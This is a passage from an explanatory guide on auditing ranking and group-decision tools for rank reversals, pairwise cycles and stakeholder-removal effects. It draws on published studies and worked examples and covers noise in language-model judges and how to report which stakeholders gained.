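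Borda, Cabral and colleagues (2025) turned these criteria into automatic tests in *Algorithmic Detection of Rank Reversals, Transitivity Violations, and Decomposition Inconsistencies*. The tests are part of Scikit-Criteria, a free Python library for multi-criteria decision analysis. They work on decision criteria, which an auditor can replace with stakeholders.

The first test makes each losing option worse in turn. On each criterion, it worsens the option's score by a random amount, up to the size of the gap between that option and the next one in the ranking. The last option has nothing below it, so the test uses the median gap between neighbours. The software repeats this with new random amounts, then reports how often the winner kept first place and how many places it fell on average. The auditor decides what counts as a pass.

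This test can push scores outside the permitted scale. In the street example, every group gives Plan C a 1, the lowest mark available, but the limit set by the median gap would allow a cut of up to 8 points to the shopkeepers' mark. Cutting it to 0 is enough to put A ahead of B, by 0.478 to 0.473. No shopkeeper could have given a 0, so this reversal couldn't occur in use. The auditor should keep altered scores within the range stakeholders can give.

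For the second and third criteria, the software ranks every pair of options separately. It counts the cycles of three and divides by the largest number possible for that many options. The third criterion is met only if there are no cycles and the order from the pairs matches the original ranking. A list of 50 options has 1,225 pairs, and Borda and colleagues warn that longer lists may be impractical. If each comparison needs a paid call to a language model, the auditor could test only the pairs near the top.

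The software is also designed for one winner per pair. With rescaling by range, however, a pair always ties when two equally weighted stakeholders disagree about it. The auditor should record these ties instead of letting the software break them.

Borda and colleagues applied all three tests to a TOPSIS ranking of nine cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin stayed first every time the software worsened another currency's criteria values. But in pairwise comparisons, the three currencies ranked just below Bitcoin formed a cycle: BNB beat Litecoin, Litecoin beat Ether, and Ether beat BNB. The same cycle appeared whether they calculated the criteria over 7 days or 15. They suggest that TOPSIS itself causes the cycle.

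The weighting could also have caused the cycle. Their software derived the weights from how much the options' scores differed on each criterion, so each pair of currencies got its own weights. Running the pairs again with the original weights would show whether the cycle comes from TOPSIS or from the weighting. An auditor should run this check on any tool that calculates weights from the options.

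A tool that meets all three criteria can still fail at step 4. With the original plans A, B and C, the street software keeps B first no matter how far anyone lowers the losers' marks within the permitted scale. Comparing the plans in pairs gives the order B, A, C, which matches the full ranking, and removing any one plan leaves the other two in the same order. The fault appears only when someone adds plan D, the copy of B. The auditor should copy both the leader and the runner-up. A copy hurts the original under division by the sum, but a slightly worse copy can help it under Borda.

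At step 3, removing only the last option isn't enough. *A simulation study on the probabilities of rank reversal* (Jiang, Liao and De Baets, 2024) found that deleting the first or last option was more likely to change the order of the others than deleting one from the middle when a method used scores on criteria, but less likely when it used pairwise comparisons. The result for scores makes sense for methods such as TOPSIS, whose reference points come from the best and worst scores.

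The dominated option added at step 5 should be chosen to exploit the formula's weakness, since a random one may not reveal it. To displace the leader under range rescaling, the auditor adds an option that the leader's supporters score very low. Under division by the sum, the auditor adds one that they score high but still below an existing option. Under Borda, the best choice is an option just below the runner-up in everyone's ranking.

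Hamel and Kostner (2024), in *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, treat this kind of reversal as a source of information. For each option, their method counts how many options it matches or beats, including itself, under the permitted set of weights that suits it worst. In one example, an option's count rises from 1 to 6 when five options it dominates are added, while its rival's count stays at 2. They suggest removing everything the winner dominates and ranking again. If another option then comes first, the original winner ranked first only because of the options it dominates.

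Their method, like a weighted sum with positive weights, can't reverse two options when one dominates the other, so an auditor of such tools can concentrate on pairs on which stakeholders disagree. An auditor of a reward model also needs to test pairs on which they agree, because reward models can violate unanimity.

Some software drops dominated options before rescaling, as an example in the Scikit-Criteria paper does. Adding a dominated option then has no effect, so the tool passes step 5. But if the auditor removes an option that dominated others, those others can return to the calculation and change the scales, so the tool still needs to be tested with step 3.

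### Change the stakeholders

The three Scikit-Criteria tests never remove a criterion. Borda and colleagues list five types of reversal, and in one of them the order changes after someone removes a criterion on which all the options score alike. They leave group decisions to future work, so an auditor of a stakeholder tool has to write steps 7 to 9 separately.

If *x* leads *y*, *y* may rightly move ahead when someone who prefers *x* leaves, but *x* should still lead if the person who leaves prefers *y* or is indifferent. The auditor should remove like-minded people together as well as one at a time. In the earlier example of ranked pairs, two voters made their favourite lose by voting. Removing just one of them leaves two majorities tied at 9 to 5, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties, and the test may miss the fault.

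For step 8, the newcomer should be indifferent between the two leading options but have views on the others. If the newcomer gave every option the same score, the range of those scores would be zero, and a tool that divides by the range would fail or fall back on a special rule. The newcomer's views on the other options can also change which options are dominated or add a conflict term to someone's weight, so the auditor can try one newcomer who likes those options and another who dislikes them.

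Voting tools that require a strict ranking need an extra check. If the software breaks ties by the options' order on the screen, an indifferent person's vote goes to whichever comes first. Entering the options in the opposite order will reveal this.

In step 9, the auditor enters one stakeholder twice and then splits a group into two halves with identical views. Neither change should alter anyone's total influence. With a language model, the auditor should also change the order in which the prompt describes the stakeholders, since the order alone can change a plan's score.

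### How often reversals occur

Wang and Triantaphyllou tested ELECTRE II and ELECTRE III on random problems with 3 to 21 options. The problems had 3 to 31 criteria for ELECTRE II and 3 to 61 for ELECTRE III, and each combination was tested on 10,000 problems. Replacing a losing option with a worse one changed the winner in at most 20% of problems for ELECTRE II and 25% for ELECTRE III. The rate usually rose with the number of options. Cycles were far more common. With as few as seven or nine options, almost every problem had one at some numbers of criteria. Failing one test didn't make a problem clearly more likely to fail another, which is a reason to run all the tests.

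They also tested ten decisions from published case studies. The table lists these alongside 27 worked examples that Borda and colleagues reproduced from papers on 20 methods, including TOPSIS, VIKOR and COPRAS.

| Failures | ELECTRE II, published decisions | ELECTRE III, published decisions | 20 methods, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner changes when a loser gets worse | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 27 |
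| Pairs contain a cycle | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 27 |
| Pairs don't reproduce the full ranking | 1 of 1 | None could be tested | 13 of 27 |

Wang and Triantaphyllou applied the third criterion only to decisions without cycles, which left one decision. Borda and colleagues counted cycles as failures of the third test too. In the nine of their 13 failures without cycles, the pairs formed a consistent order that differed from the full ranking. Many of the methods calculate divisors or reference points from all the options, so two options can rank differently when they are compared on their own. Borda and colleagues give totals for the whole collection instead of rates for each method, but they note that the cycles were concentrated in methods that measure distance from a reference region or boundary.

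The first row can't show that ELECTRE is 16 times as fragile as other methods. The two teams worsened the losing options differently, and the methods' own creators chose the 27 examples as demonstrations. Wang and Triantaphyllou also counted a reversal when the options sharing first place changed. In the Irish wastewater decision, for instance, the old winner ended up tied with another site.

Jiang and colleagues treat changes involving ties separately, calling a change from a clear order to a tie "tie making" and the opposite "tie breaking". This distinction matters for a public tool because a tie may call for a discussion, while a swap changes whom the decision favors. Their simulation covered 30 versions of 12 methods and varied six features of the problem, including the rank of the deleted option.

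Rates from random data may also differ from those in real decisions. In the example with *z*, the order flips when stakeholder 1 holds between 46.7% and 63.6% of the weight. A simulation that drew this weight evenly from 0 to 100% would produce reversals in 17% of cases, but a town that always uses equal weights would get a reversal every time. With random scores, two stakeholders also disagree about roughly half the pairs of options, whereas real stakeholders may agree more often. On the other hand, Wang and Triantaphyllou observe that reversals tend to occur when options are close, and a real shortlist may contain only close options. The most useful rate is therefore one the auditor measures on the tool's own past decisions.

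### Separate reversals from noise

Some tools give different answers to identical inputs, so one run before a change and one after it prove little. Suppose a language model puts plan P ahead of plan Q by 0.3 points on average, and the lead varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the variation follows a bell curve, P leads in 73% of runs. Two runs will rank different plans first 40% of the time even if nothing has changed. Averaging 16 runs before the change and 16 after it reduces that to less than 2%.

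The auditor therefore repeats both the original and the altered case, and compares the change between them with the variation within each. To estimate the size of a shift, Rajput and colleagues use a correction that subtracts the variation between repeats. On artificial data with no real shift, their correction averaged zero, whereas subtracting the typical noise from the typical change wrongly showed a positive shift. For a reward model, the variation comes from training, so the auditor has to train it several times on the same comparisons.

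A new option should appear in several positions, with the old options in both orders, because repeating identical calls doesn't reveal the effect of position. When Rajput and colleagues added a label similar to the wrong answer, the label moved Jev's log-odds by 0.18 if it came first in the list and by 0.10 if it came last.

Tracking accuracy alone would have missed most of these changes. Jev's accuracy was 85.5% with two labels and between 85.3% and 86.1% after a third was added, although even an unrelated label changed some of the top choices. Accuracy stayed about the same because some answers became right while others became wrong. Similarly, in a decision between stakeholders, some people can gain and others lose while the average stays the same.

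### Report who gained

A report should give the share of cases in which any two old options swapped order, and separately the share in which the winner changed. It should also include the number of options in each case, since a tool can look much worse just because its lists are longer. If every pair had an independent 1% chance of swapping, about 10% of lists with five options would contain a swap, but 85% of lists with 20 options would.

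Each reversal also needs its margin and the names of those who benefited. For the example with *z*, the entry could read:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Change | Added *z*, which every other option dominates |
| Old pairs that swapped | 1 of 3 |
| Winner | Changed from *y* to *x* |
| Break-even weight for stakeholder 1 | Fell from 63.6% to 46.7% |
| Effect on stakeholder 1 | Winning option scores 10 instead of 6 |
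| Effect on stakeholder 2 | Winning option scores 13 instead of 20 |

If the same stakeholder gains in most of the entries, the fault amounts to a bias in that stakeholder's favor. If that stakeholder can also submit options, the auditor should check whether it has submitted any that nobody was likely to choose.

### Why a tool can pass and still choose badly

Wang and Triantaphyllou point out that a decision that passes their first test could still be reversed, because they replaced only one option with one random alternative. More trials reduce this uncertainty only gradually. If 100 random additions cause no reversal, the true rate could still be about 3%, since a fault that common would escape 100 independent trials about 5% of the time. Someone who wants to change the result also won't choose additions at random. For a fixed formula, a proof that each option's total doesn't depend on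 the other options is stronger evidence than any number of trials.

A ranking can also be stable without serving anyone. For example, a tool that listed plans alphabetically would pass every option test without taking any stakeholder's interests into account. The auditor can catch this by checking that an option moves up when everyone raises its score, but wrong weights are harder to find.

Shkurina (2026), in *Does better weight estimation mean better decisions?*, simulated choices among ten options with known true weights. A simulated expert ranked the criteria by importance, sometimes swapping neighbours by mistake, and a formula turned that ranking into weights. The tool then added up the weighted scores, which were already on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, so adding or removing options could not reverse the order of two others. Even at the lowest error level, it picked the truly best option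 only about 75% of the time. A correction to the weights raised this to between 86% and 92%, but it used information from the simulation about whether each weight was too high or too low, which a real expert wouldn't reliably know.
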